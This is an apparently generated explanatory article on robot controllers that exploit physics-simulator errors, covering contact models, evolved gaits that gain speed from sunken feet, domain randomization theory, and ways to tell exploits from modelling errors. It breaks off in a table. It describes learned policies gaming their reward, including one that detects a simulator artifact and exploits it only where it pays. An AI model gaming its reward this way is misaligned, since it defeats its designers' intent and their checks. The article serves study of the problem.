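# Domain randomization and cross-simulator testing as filters on simulator-exploiting robot behaviors

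## What is a simulator exploit, and how does simulated contact make one possible?

A simulator exploit is a behavior that a robot's controller learns in simulation and that earns its reward only because the simulated physics is wrong. For example, a walking robot may gain speed from a fault in how its simulator handles a foot that has sunk into the floor. Such behaviors score well throughout training and then fail on the real robot. Engineers mostly counter them by varying the simulated physics or by testing in a second simulator with different faults.

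### Policies, rewards and physics engines

The controller is a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses (joint angles, camera images, touch) to what it does next (motor torques or target positions). Today it is usually a neural network. A designer writes a reward rather than the behavior itself. The reward is a number that accumulates over a trial, such as distance covered minus a penalty for energy used, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Evolutionary algorithms, which produced many of the earliest exploits, score a population of controllers, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat; researchers in that field call the reward "fitness". In both cases only the score guides the search, so the algorithm doesn't favor a realistic gait over a physically absurd one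 with the same score.

Both methods need a great many trials. Collins, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Physics Simulators for Robotic Applications*, explain that these are run on a computer because robots are expensive, fragile and scarce, while a simulation can run faster than real time, in many copies at once, without anyone resetting the scene. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robot hands, illustrates the savings in time and hardware with a simulated hand that learns to turn a cube between its fingers. OpenAI's original training run took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors. Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that runs all the physics on the graphics processor, reproduced the result in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

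Every such simulator contains a physics engine, the software that computes motion and contact forces. It advances the simulation in small time steps (1/120 of a second for the hand in Isaac Gym). At each step it finds bodies that touch or overlap, computes the forces between them, and updates the motion of every body. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) consider the algorithms for free motion settled. They find the difficulty in contact, where the equations change form each time a foot lands, slips or lifts.

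### How an engine computes contact

Rigid bodies cannot overlap. The force between them can only push, and it is zero when they are apart. Friction follows Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the friction coefficient. The surfaces stick until friction reaches that limit, then slide, with friction acting opposite to the direction of sliding.

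These rules are simple to state but awkward to compute, because neither gives the force as a function of the bodies' positions. A box resting on the floor is at distance zero from it whether the box weighs one kilogram or a thousand. An engine therefore needs a contact model, a set of rules for calculating the forces between touching bodies. Boeing (2009) sorts these models into three families in *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, a doctoral thesis on evolving robot controllers.

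Penalty methods put a temporary spring between bodies that overlap. The deeper the overlap, the harder the spring pushes. This is easy to program, but it only works if bodies sink into each other. A 40 kg robot standing on one foot, on a simulated floor with a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per meter, comes to rest with the foot about a centimeter deep. A stiffer spring reduces the depth but makes the calculation less stable, so a bad choice of constants can send bodies flying. Less obviously, the method can also add energy to the simulation without any work being done. A foot falling at 2 meters per second covers 2 centimeters in a time step of a hundredth of a second. If it was just above the floor at one step, it is 2 centimeters below the surface at the next, and the simulator treats the spring under it as already compressed, with 8 joules of stored energy.

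Constraint methods treat non-penetration as a condition the solution must meet. The engine solves for all contacts and joints together, finding contact forces such that no two bodies overlap at the end of the step and only touching bodies push on each other. With Coulomb friction, the exact problem is hard to solve in general, so engines solve an easier one, and each simplification introduces its own error.

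Coulomb's law of friction limits contact forces to a cone around the contact normal, but ODE, Bullet, PhysX and DART replace the round cone with a pyramid, usually four-sided, to keep the equations linear. In Le Lidec and colleagues' formulation, the pyramid allows up to √2 (about 1.41) times the correct friction along its diagonals. It also biases friction forces toward its corners. When Le Lidec and colleagues slid a simulated cube straight ahead under this model, it veered to the side.

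MuJoCo and Drake, two engines from robotics research, keep the round cone and loosen the non-penetration rule instead. As a result, sliding bodies push on each other across a gap equal to the time step times the friction coefficient μ times the sliding speed. The gap is 1 centimeter for a time step of 10 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 1 and a speed of 1 meter per second. In the same sliding test, the cube started to bounce and its energy deviated from the theoretical value. The gap shrinks with the time step, and Le Lidec and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether it matters for robots.

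MuJoCo also softens every contact slightly so that the equations have a unique answer. Le Lidec and colleagues call this a "numerical trick" with no physical purpose. The softening makes loaded contacts sink in and friction partly viscous, so objects creep when they should stick. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists the artifacts to expect from relaxed models of this kind, including sliding contacts that lift off and grasped objects that slowly slip. RaiSim, an engine popular for legged robots, corrects the non-penetration rule for sliding contacts, but its friction no longer points exactly against the motion, and a sliding body dissipates too little energy.

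The third family, impulse methods, instantly changes the velocities of colliding bodies, one contact after another, without computing forces. These methods are fast and handle collisions well, but according to Boeing they handle resting and continuous contact badly. A robot depends on these kinds of contact when it stands or holds an object.

Two settings apply to all three families. One is the number of solver iterations. Many engines use projected Gauss-Seidel, which solves the contacts one at a time, treating the others as already correct, and repeats until the answer settles. The engine may stop before then. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that Bullet's solver can return an answer that hasn't converged when it reaches a fixed limit, unlike the solvers in Drake and MuJoCo. Convergence is especially difficult for stacks and grasps. When Le Lidec and colleagues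 put a 1,000 kg cube on a one-gram cube, every solver that worked contact by contact failed to converge, even with ten thousand iterations.

The other setting is the time step. If the step is too long, a fast, thin object can pass through a wall without colliding, an error known as tunneling. Even a moderate step lets bodies overlap before the engine detects contact. The longest usable step depends on the engine. Abuelsamen describes a test by Erez and colleagues, who closed a simulated hand around a capsule and lengthened the step until the hand dropped it. The step length at which this happened varied by a factor of 500 across four engines, from milliseconds down to tens of microseconds. MuJoCo tolerated the longest steps, though Erez and colleagues also wrote MuJoCo.

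Some of this is inherited from older engines. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), a paper on a newer contact engine, points out that ODE, Bullet and PhysX began mainly as engines for animation and games, where motion has to look right. PhysX now runs underneath Isaac Gym, and MuJoCo runs underneath MJX and MJWarp, its two versions for graphics processors and similar chips. The move to massively parallel training therefore mostly kept the old contact models. Abuelsamen adds that Newton, a recent engine, offers several contact solvers, so readers of the literature can no longer tell from a simulator's name alone which errors it makes.

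### From a sunken foot to a faster gait

An error in the contact model becomes an exploit only when a behavior can trigger it, triggering it raises the behavior's score, and the search finds that behavior. Boeing describes how this happens when an evolutionary algorithm tunes the gait of a two-legged robot.

When a simulated robot's foot lands, part of it can end a time step below the floor. The engine finds several overlapping points, and a typical algorithm pushes out the deepest one, then moves to the next. But pushing out the toe rotates the foot, which may drive the heel further in or create a new point of contact. The new contact goes undetected because searching again inside the loop would take too much computation. After a limited number of rounds, the engine moves on with some of the foot still in the floor.

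At the next step it has to deal with what is left. The non-penetration condition in the form that Beker and colleagues write it is

d/Δt + v ≥ 0,

where d is the gap between the surfaces (negative when they overlap), Δt is the time step and v is the speed at which the surfaces separate at the end of the step. For an overlap of 2 centimeters and a step of 10 milliseconds, v has to be at least 2 meters per second. The overlap is then gone, but the speed is not. A loose box that leaves the floor at 2 meters per second rises about 20 centimeters, and no motor has done any work to lift it.

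Engine designers know about this problem. Beker and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a setting in ODE and Bullet called the error reduction parameter, which makes the solver remove only a fraction of the overlap at each step. With the fraction at 0.2, the solver corrects the 2-centimeter overlap at 0.4 meters per second instead of 2, so the box still gains free energy, but only a twenty-fifth as much. The drawback is that the foot stays in the floor for longer. MuJoCo replaces the correction with a spring and damper, which also need tuning.

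The correction gives the robot an extra push upward or forward. Suppose one controller in the population stamps a little harder than the others. Its foot sinks deeper, the correction is larger, and the robot covers more ground in the allotted time. The algorithm copies this higher-scoring controller with variations, and some of the copies stamp harder still. Boeing argues that the resulting scores can be far above those of any gait that doesn't exploit the correction, so the whole population comes to depend on deep interpenetration. Selection produces this behavior without any intent on the robot's part, because deeper contact scores higher. A real floor gives no such push, so on hardware the robot stamps without gaining the extra distance.

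Boeing presents this as a common pattern but gives no measurements for it, such as depths, impulses, or the number of evolved gaits that did it. The mechanism is convincing because each step follows from how the engines work, but that doesn't show how often it occurs.

### Documented cases

The best-known record of such behavior is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in evolutionary computation for anecdotes about programs that had surprised them, and published 32 of the 90 submissions. They were looking for good stories, so the collection is weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs. It does give first-hand accounts of what went wrong and, often, of what happened after researchers fixed the problem.

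The case closest to Boeing's comes from Cheney and colleagues, who evolved the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a rule of thumb that gave bodies with fewer cells longer time steps. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells. The long steps let the bottom cells sink into the ground before the engine detected a collision, the engine responded with an upward force, and the creatures vibrated swiftly across the floor. Having so few cells made the simulation coarser and so enlarged the error that the creatures exploited. To get more realistic results, the researchers added damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

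Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures show an exploit that doesn't involve contact. Sims evolved bodies made of connected blocks together with the small neural networks that moved them, and rewarded some of them for swimming. The simulator at first used a simple Euler method to advance the motion. In its most basic form, this method computes each new position from the old velocity and each new velocity from the old force, as if neither changed during the step. This is accurate enough for slow motion, but the errors accumulate when motion is fast, and some creatures evolved to swim at unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

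A textbook calculation shows why a simulated creature would gain energy from quick, small movements. If the basic Euler method simulates a weight on a spring, every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a step of 10 milliseconds, a weight that swings once a second gains 0.4 percent per step, and one that swings five times a second gains nearly 10 percent. These figures are for an ideal spring, not Sims's swimmers, but in both cases faster movements gain more energy. Most current robotics engines use a variant that updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, which prevents this steady growth as long as the steps are short.

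Sims's jumping creatures exploited a second fault, in collision handling. When two corners of a creature's body struck each other in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. Sims patched both faults, and evolution then produced many other ways of moving that broke no physical laws. In this case, at least, the exploits had kept the search from finding workable solutions, and fixing the physics was enough to let it find them. That may not always be enough, because a task may be so hard that the search can find only the exploit.

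Reinforcement learning also produces simulator exploits. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) mentions the simulated agents of Baker and colleagues, which gained an unexpected advantage from faults in their physics engine. Muratore and colleagues find such behavior interesting in work that stays in simulation but highly undesirable in work meant for a robot.

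### What counts as an exploit

More exactly, a simulator exploit is a behavior whose reward depends on an error in the simulated physics and is lost when that error is removed. The error must be the source of the reward, as the corrective impulse is for the stamping gait.

A simulator exploit is a narrower idea than the gap between simulation and reality. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real world. The performance gap is the difference between the reward a particular policy collects in simulation and the reward it collects in reality. They warn that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by exploiting inaccuracies in the model. This would produce a large performance gap, but so would many other things.

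A modelling error is any difference between simulated and real physics, and not every such error leads to an exploit. Muratore and colleagues describe an ordinary case in which the simulation sets friction too low, as often happens because friction is hard to model, and the policy then sends motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. The policy earned its reward by moving, which is also possible in the real world, and somewhat stronger commands would recover that reward. No comparable adjustment would work for the stamping gait, because it relies on a gain from sinking into the floor that real floors do not provide. Other modelling errors do not affect the reward. The contact-by-contact solvers that Le Lidec and colleagues tested produced spurious forces that seemed to stretch a resting cube but did not affect its motion, so a policy rewarded only for motion could gain nothing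 from them.

The line between an exploit and a miscalibrated behavior is not always clear. A gripper that relies on 41 percent too much friction along a diagonal would work in reality if it squeezed harder. Whether to call its grip an exploit or miscalibrated depends on how much of its reward remains after the friction error is corrected. Both kinds of policy fail on the real robot, so telling them apart requires tests aimed at the suspected simulator error, such as measuring how deeply the simulated bodies overlap.

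Unwanted behavior that real physics allows is also distinct from a simulator exploit. When Sims first rewarded creatures for average speed over the ground, evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some that somersaulted to keep going. Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground. The search produced creatures with a few big blocks on top of a long thin pole, which kicked their foot up and toppled head first. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, these creatures exploited the reward and not the simulator. More accurate or varied physics would not have prevented this, because a real tower also picks up speed as it falls. The fault was in the scoring, and Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

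Some remedies for true exploits work without anyone first finding the faulty line of code. Domain randomization trains the policy across many versions of a simulation with randomly drawn properties, so the learning algorithm maximizes the average reward over all of them rather than the reward in any one. Its common form, parameter randomization, varies masses, friction coefficients, motor strengths and delays but keeps the same engine and contact model. A simulator ensemble goes further and trains one policy in several physics engines. Boeing proposed this for evolved gaits and tried it on a walking robot, reasoning that each engine resolves interpenetration with a different algorithm, so a gait that benefits from a foot sinking deep into the ground in one engine is unlikely to benefit in all of them. A cross-simulator test, which roboticists also call sim-to-sim, runs the finished policy,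 unchanged, in an engine that was not used to train it.

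## Why should varying the simulator remove an exploit, and when does it fail to?

A simulator exploit depends on a particular error in the simulated physics. If that error changes between training trials, a gait built on it scores well in some trials and badly in others, while a gait that relies on physics common to all trials scores about the same in each. A learning algorithm that adds up scores over many trials should then favor the more consistent gait. Jakobi (1997) worked out this argument in detail in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, about twenty years before domain randomization became standard in robot learning.

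### The envelope of noise

A simulation covers only some features of the real world, and it gets those slightly wrong. Jakobi uses "base set" for the interactions between robot and environment that the designer sets out to model. For a small wheeled robot, these might be how the wheels respond to motor signals and how the infrared sensors respond to a nearby wall. Everything else that a controller could come to depend on is an "implementation aspect", which the program needs in order to run but which has no basis in reality. The upward push on a foot that has sunk into the floor is an implementation aspect.

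On this account, a controller will work on the real robot if its behavior depends on the base set and nothing else in the simulation (base set exclusive), and if it still works when the real features differ somewhat from their simulated versions (base set robust). The stamping gait fails because it isn't exclusive, while a policy whose motor commands are slightly too weak for real friction fails because it isn't robust.

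The designer forces both properties by varying the simulation from trial to trial. Implementation aspects change so much that no controller can depend on them and still do well every time. Base-set features change a little, roughly by how inaccurate the designer estimates they are. Jakobi calls a controller "reliably fit" if it scores highly in all its trials. If the versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common across trials, that aspect can't have helped the controller in all of them. A reliably fit controller must therefore owe its score to the base set, which stays nearly the same.

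The hard part is finding the implementation aspects, which Jakobi warns can be "subtle and hard to spot". In one of his simulations, he knew only that a camera pixel pointed at a black wall would return a value between 0 and 13. The program needed a rule for choosing the value, such as returning 7 every time or a new random number at each instant, but a controller could come to depend on either rule. He therefore switched between several rules from trial to trial, so that controllers could rely only on the range.

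Random numbers within a trial are not enough to remove an exploit. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had run into this problem two years earlier in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. They evolved neural-network controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimeters across, in simulations with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice as much. They ran evolution five times at each noise level for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving toward a lamp. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and judged by eye, on a scale of 10, how well its behavior matched the simulation. The match was best at the measured noise level, averaging 8.0 for obstacles and 7.8 for the lamp, compared with 6.2 and 5.6 without noise and 6.8 and 5.4 with double noise.

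These are small samples and subjective scores, but the cause of failure is clear for two of the controllers. One, evolved without noise, circled the arena forever in simulation by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things. The other, evolved with double noise, steered toward the lamp using one light sensor on each side. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, both sensors received slightly too little light to register. In simulation, the excess noise kept pushing both readings over the threshold, which drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

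The extra noise was present in every trial, so a controller could rely on it like any other regularity. Jakobi concluded that the noise level has to change between trials, along with everything else.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Jakobi tried the method on two robots. In one task, a Khepera passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn toward that side at the next junction. The simulation, about 300 lines of code, contained no junction. The simulated robot drove down one corridor, then the program rotated it by ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of another. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so the program set the infrared readings from that stretch of wall to be high, low or random, depending on the trial. On the real robot, an evolved network turned the correct way in all 60 trials, which included corridors of three widths.

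In the other task, a camera-guided robot hanging from a gantry had to move to a white triangle rather than a white square while lamps overhead flashed at different frequencies. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers that other researchers had evolved on the physical gantry for the same task failed completely under the flashing lamps.

These are strong results for such crude simulations, but they don't show that the variation produced them. Jakobi reports real-world trials for only one network per task, and none for networks evolved in the same simulations without the variation. Too much variation can also leave the search with no working controller. In the gantry experiment, repeated runs with the type of network used in the earlier gantry work produced no reliably fit controller, and Jakobi had to switch to a different type.

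*Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) describes a different remedy from randomization, which is to arrange the simulator's errors so that no behavior can benefit from them. Jakobi evolved a walking controller for an eight-legged robot without varying the simulation, so the experiment doesn't test randomization. The simulated physics was wrong, since even a leg in the air could add to the robot's speed. But a leg added more the lower it was, so the best-scoring gait pressed down the legs moving in the useful direction and lifted the others, as a real walking robot should. Jakobi reports that the controllers worked on the real robot but gives no measurements.

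Stanton's *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics* comes closer to a test, although only in simulation. He evolved a four-legged walker to cross a wall, adding random noise to the weights of its neural network each time the program built it. He then tested the finished controllers with a random friction coefficient, as a stand-in for the unknown real world. Controllers evolved with noisy weights did as well as before, while those evolved without noise did worse. Stanton takes this as support for noise as a route to robustness and leaves exclusivity open. His setup could hardly have settled that question, because all the runs, including those with random friction, used the ODE engine with the same friction pyramid and the same error reduction parameter of 0.2. A gait that exploited either could have passed the test.

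### Average return and worst-case return

Robot learning now states the goal as an average. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy and ξ for the properties of one simulator, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The designer chooses a probability distribution for ξ. If J(θ, ξ) is the total reward of policy θ in simulator ξ, domain randomization looks for the θ that maximizes

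J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)],

where E is the average over all the simulators that the distribution can produce.

A behavior can have a high average score without scoring well in every simulator. Suppose a legitimate gait scores 6 in every simulator, while an exploit scores 10 where some artifact is present, such as the corrective push from the floor, and 0 where it is absent. If the artifact is present in a fraction p of the simulators, the exploit averages 10p. This is more than 6 when p exceeds 0.6, so the training objective can favor the exploit even if it fails completely in almost 40 percent of the simulators.

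The same calculation shows a gap in the 1997 argument. Jakobi also selected controllers by their average score, over eight or ten trials, and expected the reliable ones to score highest in the long run. That holds only if unreliable controllers can't score much higher when they succeed. On the gantry they couldn't, because the score was 100 minus the final distance to the triangle, so no trick could beat a robot that drove there. A reward for speed has no such maximum, so an unreliable controller could still have the highest average if it were fast enough when it succeeded.

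A worst-case objective ranks policies by their lowest score across the simulators. An exploit that fails in any simulator (p below 1) has a lowest score of 0, so the honest gait ranks higher. However, training for the worst simulator makes a policy cautious, which may reduce its performance in ordinary ones.

Training can also compromise between the average and the worst case. EPOpt maximizes the average over only the worst-scoring fraction ε of simulators. The exploit in this example then wins only when p exceeds 1 − 0.4ε, or 0.96 when training uses the worst tenth. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) compared EPOpt with other methods and found, as expected, that it did better in difficult simulators, such as those with low friction, and worse in the standard one. Averaging can also hide safety problems. A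 policy can keep a measure of unsafe behavior within its limit on average over randomized simulators and still exceed that limit on the real robot, so *SPiDR* (2025) uses a pessimistic upper bound on the measure's real-world value.

### Too few simulators

Training can only sample the distribution. With n sampled simulators ξ₁ to ξₙ, the algorithm maximizes the sample average

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)].

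Muratore and colleagues show that the best score on such a sample overstates, on average, what any policy can achieve over the whole distribution. They call the difference the simulation optimization bias:

b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0.

The inequality follows in three steps. Let θ* be the policy with the best true average.

1. On any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates: max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*).
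2. This holds for every sample, so it also holds for the average over all possible samples: E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ*)].
3. The choice of θ* doesn't depend on the sample, so its sample score is right on average: E[Ĵₙ(θ*)] = J(θ*) = max J(θ).

The bias comes from choosing the policy and scoring it on the same simulators. If p = 0.25 in the example above, the honest gait is truly best, with an average of 6 against 2.5 for the exploit. A single sampled simulator has a one-in-four chance of containing the artifact, in which case the exploit scores 10. The expected best score is therefore 7, a bias of 1. With two simulators, the exploit scores higher only if both contain the artifact, and the bias falls to 0.25. With ten, at least seven must contain it, which happens about once in 285 draws, and the bias is about 0.004.

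Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias never grows, on average, as simulators are added, but it can shrink slowly. In their example, a catapult may stand on Mars or on Venus, and the aim is to keep its shot as low as possible. After 30 samples, a bias of about 0.9 meters in the shot's height remained.

Their training algorithm checks for this problem by training a candidate policy on one set of simulators and several reference policies on fresh sets, then comparing them on the fresh sets. If the candidate falls too far behind, training starts again with more simulators. Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real devices, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole, while policies trained with randomization mostly worked. This is good evidence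 that randomization helps with transfer, but weaker evidence that it removes exploits, because a policy tuned too closely to slightly wrong masses and delays would fail in the same way.

The bias also misses any artifact that all the simulators share, because it compares a sample of simulators with the distribution they came from, not with reality. With such an artifact, the exploit scores 10 on every sample and its true average is also 10, so the bias is zero however many simulators are sampled. The policy passes the check on fresh simulators and then earns 0 on the real robot.

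### What theory guarantees, and the role of memory

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known guarantees. It considers M simulators, one of which matches the real world exactly, although nobody knows which. Each trial takes place in a simulator drawn at random, and the policy doesn't receive its identity. The sim-to-real gap is how much less reward the policy from domain randomization earns in the real world than the best possible policy would earn there. If a trial has H steps and each step earns at most 1, the gap can't be larger than H.

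Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can be much smaller. If every pair of simulators responds clearly differently to at least one action in some situation, the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. Without that condition, it grows at most roughly with the square root of H, and they show that no policy can avoid square-root growth in the worst case. For a trial of 10,000 steps, the square root is 100, so the loss per step becomes small in long trials. But the bounds also depend on the number of simulators and other constants, which can be large.

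These results apply to policies with memory, which can use everything that has happened so far in the trial. Such a policy can infer which simulator it is in from how its body responds, and adapt its behavior. This is called implicit system identification. OpenAI's Dactyl, a robot hand trained in randomized simulations, used a network with memory, which made this possible. Chen and colleagues argue that a policy without memory can't identify its simulator, and that in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to H.

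One step of their proof shows how an exploit can survive domain randomization. Suppose that some policy loses at most C in each of the M simulators, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Domain randomization finds the policy with the best average, so that policy also loses at most C on average, or MC in total. But all of that loss could fall on the one simulator that matches the real world, as when the policy exploits an artifact present in all the others.

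The guarantees depend on strong assumptions:

- The real world must be in the set. If every simulator contains the same solver error, this assumption is false and the theorem gives no bound.
- When parameters vary continuously, there must be some probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. The bound divides by that probability, so needlessly wide ranges weaken it.
- The robot must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. A robot that falls and can't get up violates this.

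Real robots sometimes fall outside the simulated set. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes work on a four-legged robot in which randomizing the dynamics was not enough until engineers improved the model of the robot's motors.

Later theory has relaxed some of the other limits. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, point out that the bound for clearly different simulators grows with the cube of their number. They study a method that first fits the parameter distribution to data recorded on the real system. They prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters as the amount of data grows. They still assume that the simulator family contains these parameters. Fitting to real data can identify the right friction coefficient, but it can't remove a solver error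 that is present at every setting.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a paper on balancing a pole on a cart, adds that all the bounds its authors could find require a finite set of actions. Most robot motors accept a continuous range of commands. The theorems therefore explain how randomization can succeed, but they don't guarantee that it will succeed on any particular robot.

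### A policy that recognizes the artifact

Memory makes a small gap possible, but it also lets an exploit survive. Return to the two gaits, and suppose that the policy can tell whether the artifact is present. It uses the exploit where it works and the honest gait everywhere else. Its average is

10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p,

which is more than 6 at any p above 0. At p = 0.25 it earns 7.0, while the exploit alone would earn only 2.5.

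| Share of simulators with the artifact (p) | Exploit always | Honest gait always | Exploit only where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

A worst-case objective doesn't remove this policy either. The policy's lowest score is 6, the same as the honest gait's, so the objective ranks the two equally.

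Recognizing the artifact usually takes time. The robot might have to stamp once to see whether the floor throws it upward, and that time is wasted in simulators where it doesn't. If the test lowers the score by c per trial, it is worth doing when 4p is greater than c. When c is 0.4, the artifact is worth looking for if it appears in more than a tenth of the simulators.

The surviving exploit does little harm if the policy correctly detects that the real floor lacks the artifact, because the robot then walks normally apart from the test. But the policy can misidentify the floor. A real floor might be springy enough to resemble the simulated push, for example, and the robot would then start to stamp. Training penalizes such mistakes only in the simulators it includes, so it can't penalize one made on a real floor.

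For training on average return to remove an exploit, then, three conditions have to hold:

- **The artifact varies.** It must be missing, or too weak to be useful, in some of the sampled simulators.
- **Failure costs more than success gains.** In the example, the exploit gains 4 where it works and loses 6 where it fails. Weighted by how often each happens, the loss must be larger: 6(1 − p) > 4p.
- **The policy can't detect the artifact,** or can't do so cheaply enough to make switching worthwhile.

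Varying the simulator removes exploits that fail badly without the artifact more readily than it removes mild ones. Suppose a basically sound gait gains some extra speed from the artifact, earning 10 with it and 5 without it. Where the artifact is missing, this gait earns only 1 less than one that never uses the artifact, so it does better on average whenever p, the probability that the artifact is present, exceeds 0.2. The threshold for the more severe exploit was 0.6. The mild exploit also loses less on the real robot, which makes it less dangerous but harder to notice.

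Removing the policy's memory to prevent detection would also remove the adaptation that keeps the gap small. A policy without memory can still react to the artifact if its sensors register it directly, for example as a sudden upward speed just after a foot lands.

### Why randomizing parameters leaves solver errors in place

Parameter randomization often fails to remove an exploit because it doesn't vary the artifact the exploit depends on. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), whose *PolySim* system trains humanoid robots in several simulation engines at once, call parameter randomization "structurally limited". However widely the masses and friction coefficients range, every sample keeps the same contact solver, time-stepping method and modelling choices.

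In the stamping gait, the speed at which the engine pushes a sunken foot out of the floor depends on the overlap and the solver's settings, not on mass or friction. If a designer drew a thousand combinations of mass and friction, the push would be present in all of them, so p in the example is 1.

Randomizing the solver's settings helps less than one might expect. A shorter time step reduces the overlap, because a landing foot travels less far before the engine detects the contact. But the engine divides the overlap by the time step to get the speed of the push, so the two effects cancel, and at any step length the foot can leave the floor as fast as it arrived. Varying the error reduction parameter changes the size of the push but not its upward direction, so stamping always gains something. Jakobi warned about this situation, in which all versions of an implementation aspect still have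 something in common.

Applying random forces to the robot's body is another easy way to vary the simulator. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites a finding by Valassakis and colleagues that this method is competitive with online adaptation when the simulated physics is wrong. Random forces could disrupt an exploit that needs precise timing, but they don't remove the push from the floor, and a gait that tolerates some shoving can still use it.

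Parameter randomization can protect against a solver error when the error has the same effect as a change in one of the parameters. For example, the friction pyramid allows up to 1.41 times the correct friction along its diagonals. Suppose a gripper trains with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1 and always pulls along a diagonal. To succeed in every sample, it needs a grip that holds at an effective coefficient of 0.5 × 1.41, about 0.71. On a real surface with a coefficient of 0.8 the object stays in place, but at 0.6 it slips. If the designer extends the range down to 0.35, the grip holds on real surfaces down to about 0.5. The error is still present in every sample, but the grip now has a safety margin that offsets it, whereas the stamping gait has no such margin.

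The designer can get samples without a given solver error only by changing the rules for contact, most directly by adding another physics engine. Lei and colleagues prove that a mixture of engines can have a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single one, assuming that some mixture is closer to reality than each engine alone. The choice of engines matters for the same reason as the choice of parameters. ODE, Bullet and PhysX share a friction pyramid, so it would still be present in every sample if a policy were trained in all three.

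## How can an exploit be told apart from an ordinary modelling error?

A policy that succeeds in simulation but fails on the robot may have been exploiting the simulator, but the failure alone doesn't prove it. A robot can fall because its real motors respond 20 milliseconds late when the simulated ones responded at once, or because its battery weighs a kilogram more than the simulated one. In these cases, the policy did not get its simulated reward from the error. Researchers need a test inside the simulator to show that a reward did depend on an error.

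### Failures with other causes

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm in simulation to assemble small parts. They traced most of the mismatch between the simulated and real arms to joint friction and imperfect gravity compensation, the motor torque that holds the arm up against its own weight. To check this, they took a policy trained without either error and added each one to the simulation separately, and the arm stopped well short of its target.

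Tang and colleagues fixed the problem without retraining the policy. The policy outputs small displacements, which the controller normally adds to the arm's current position. They added each displacement to the previous target position instead, so if friction holds the arm back, the target keeps moving ahead and the motors push harder. With this change, the error stayed at about 2 millimeters in simulation and on the real arm.

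The success of such a repair is evidence against an exploit, because the intended motion was physically possible and the arm only lacked the force to complete it.

Badly fitted parameters can also coincide with complete failure. Abuelsamen describes an experiment that ranked several fitted models of a robot by error and compared the resulting grasps on hardware. The best model led to 8 successes in 10 attempts and the worst to none. *ReDex* (2026), a method for repairing hand policies on the real robot, is also meant to correct ordinary *domain differences* of this kind, namely friction, mass distribution and worn hardware.

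A policy can earn less reward outside training even when the simulated physics is not the cause. One possible cause is the random variation that reinforcement learning adds to a policy's actions so that it tries new things. *Beyond Binary* (2026), a paper on touch sensing for robot hands, suggests that this variation may have jiggled some pegs into their holes during training, which would have inflated the rewards of weaker policies.

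Other physics errors only reduce the policy's reward, so the policy can't be exploiting them. In the same paper's simulation, pegs jammed in tight holes, probably because of approximate meshes and solver errors. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) dropped a perfectly centered peg from 1 millimeter above a simulated hole. The peg stopped on the rim or jammed with the default output of each of three automatic methods for modelling the hole.

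### What a separating test has to show

An engineer can separate the two cases by measuring the suspected artifact, correcting it, and then letting the policy adjust.

| Step | Result for an exploit | Result for an ordinary modelling error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the artifact while the policy earns its reward | Large, and it coincides with the reward | Small, or unrelated to the reward |
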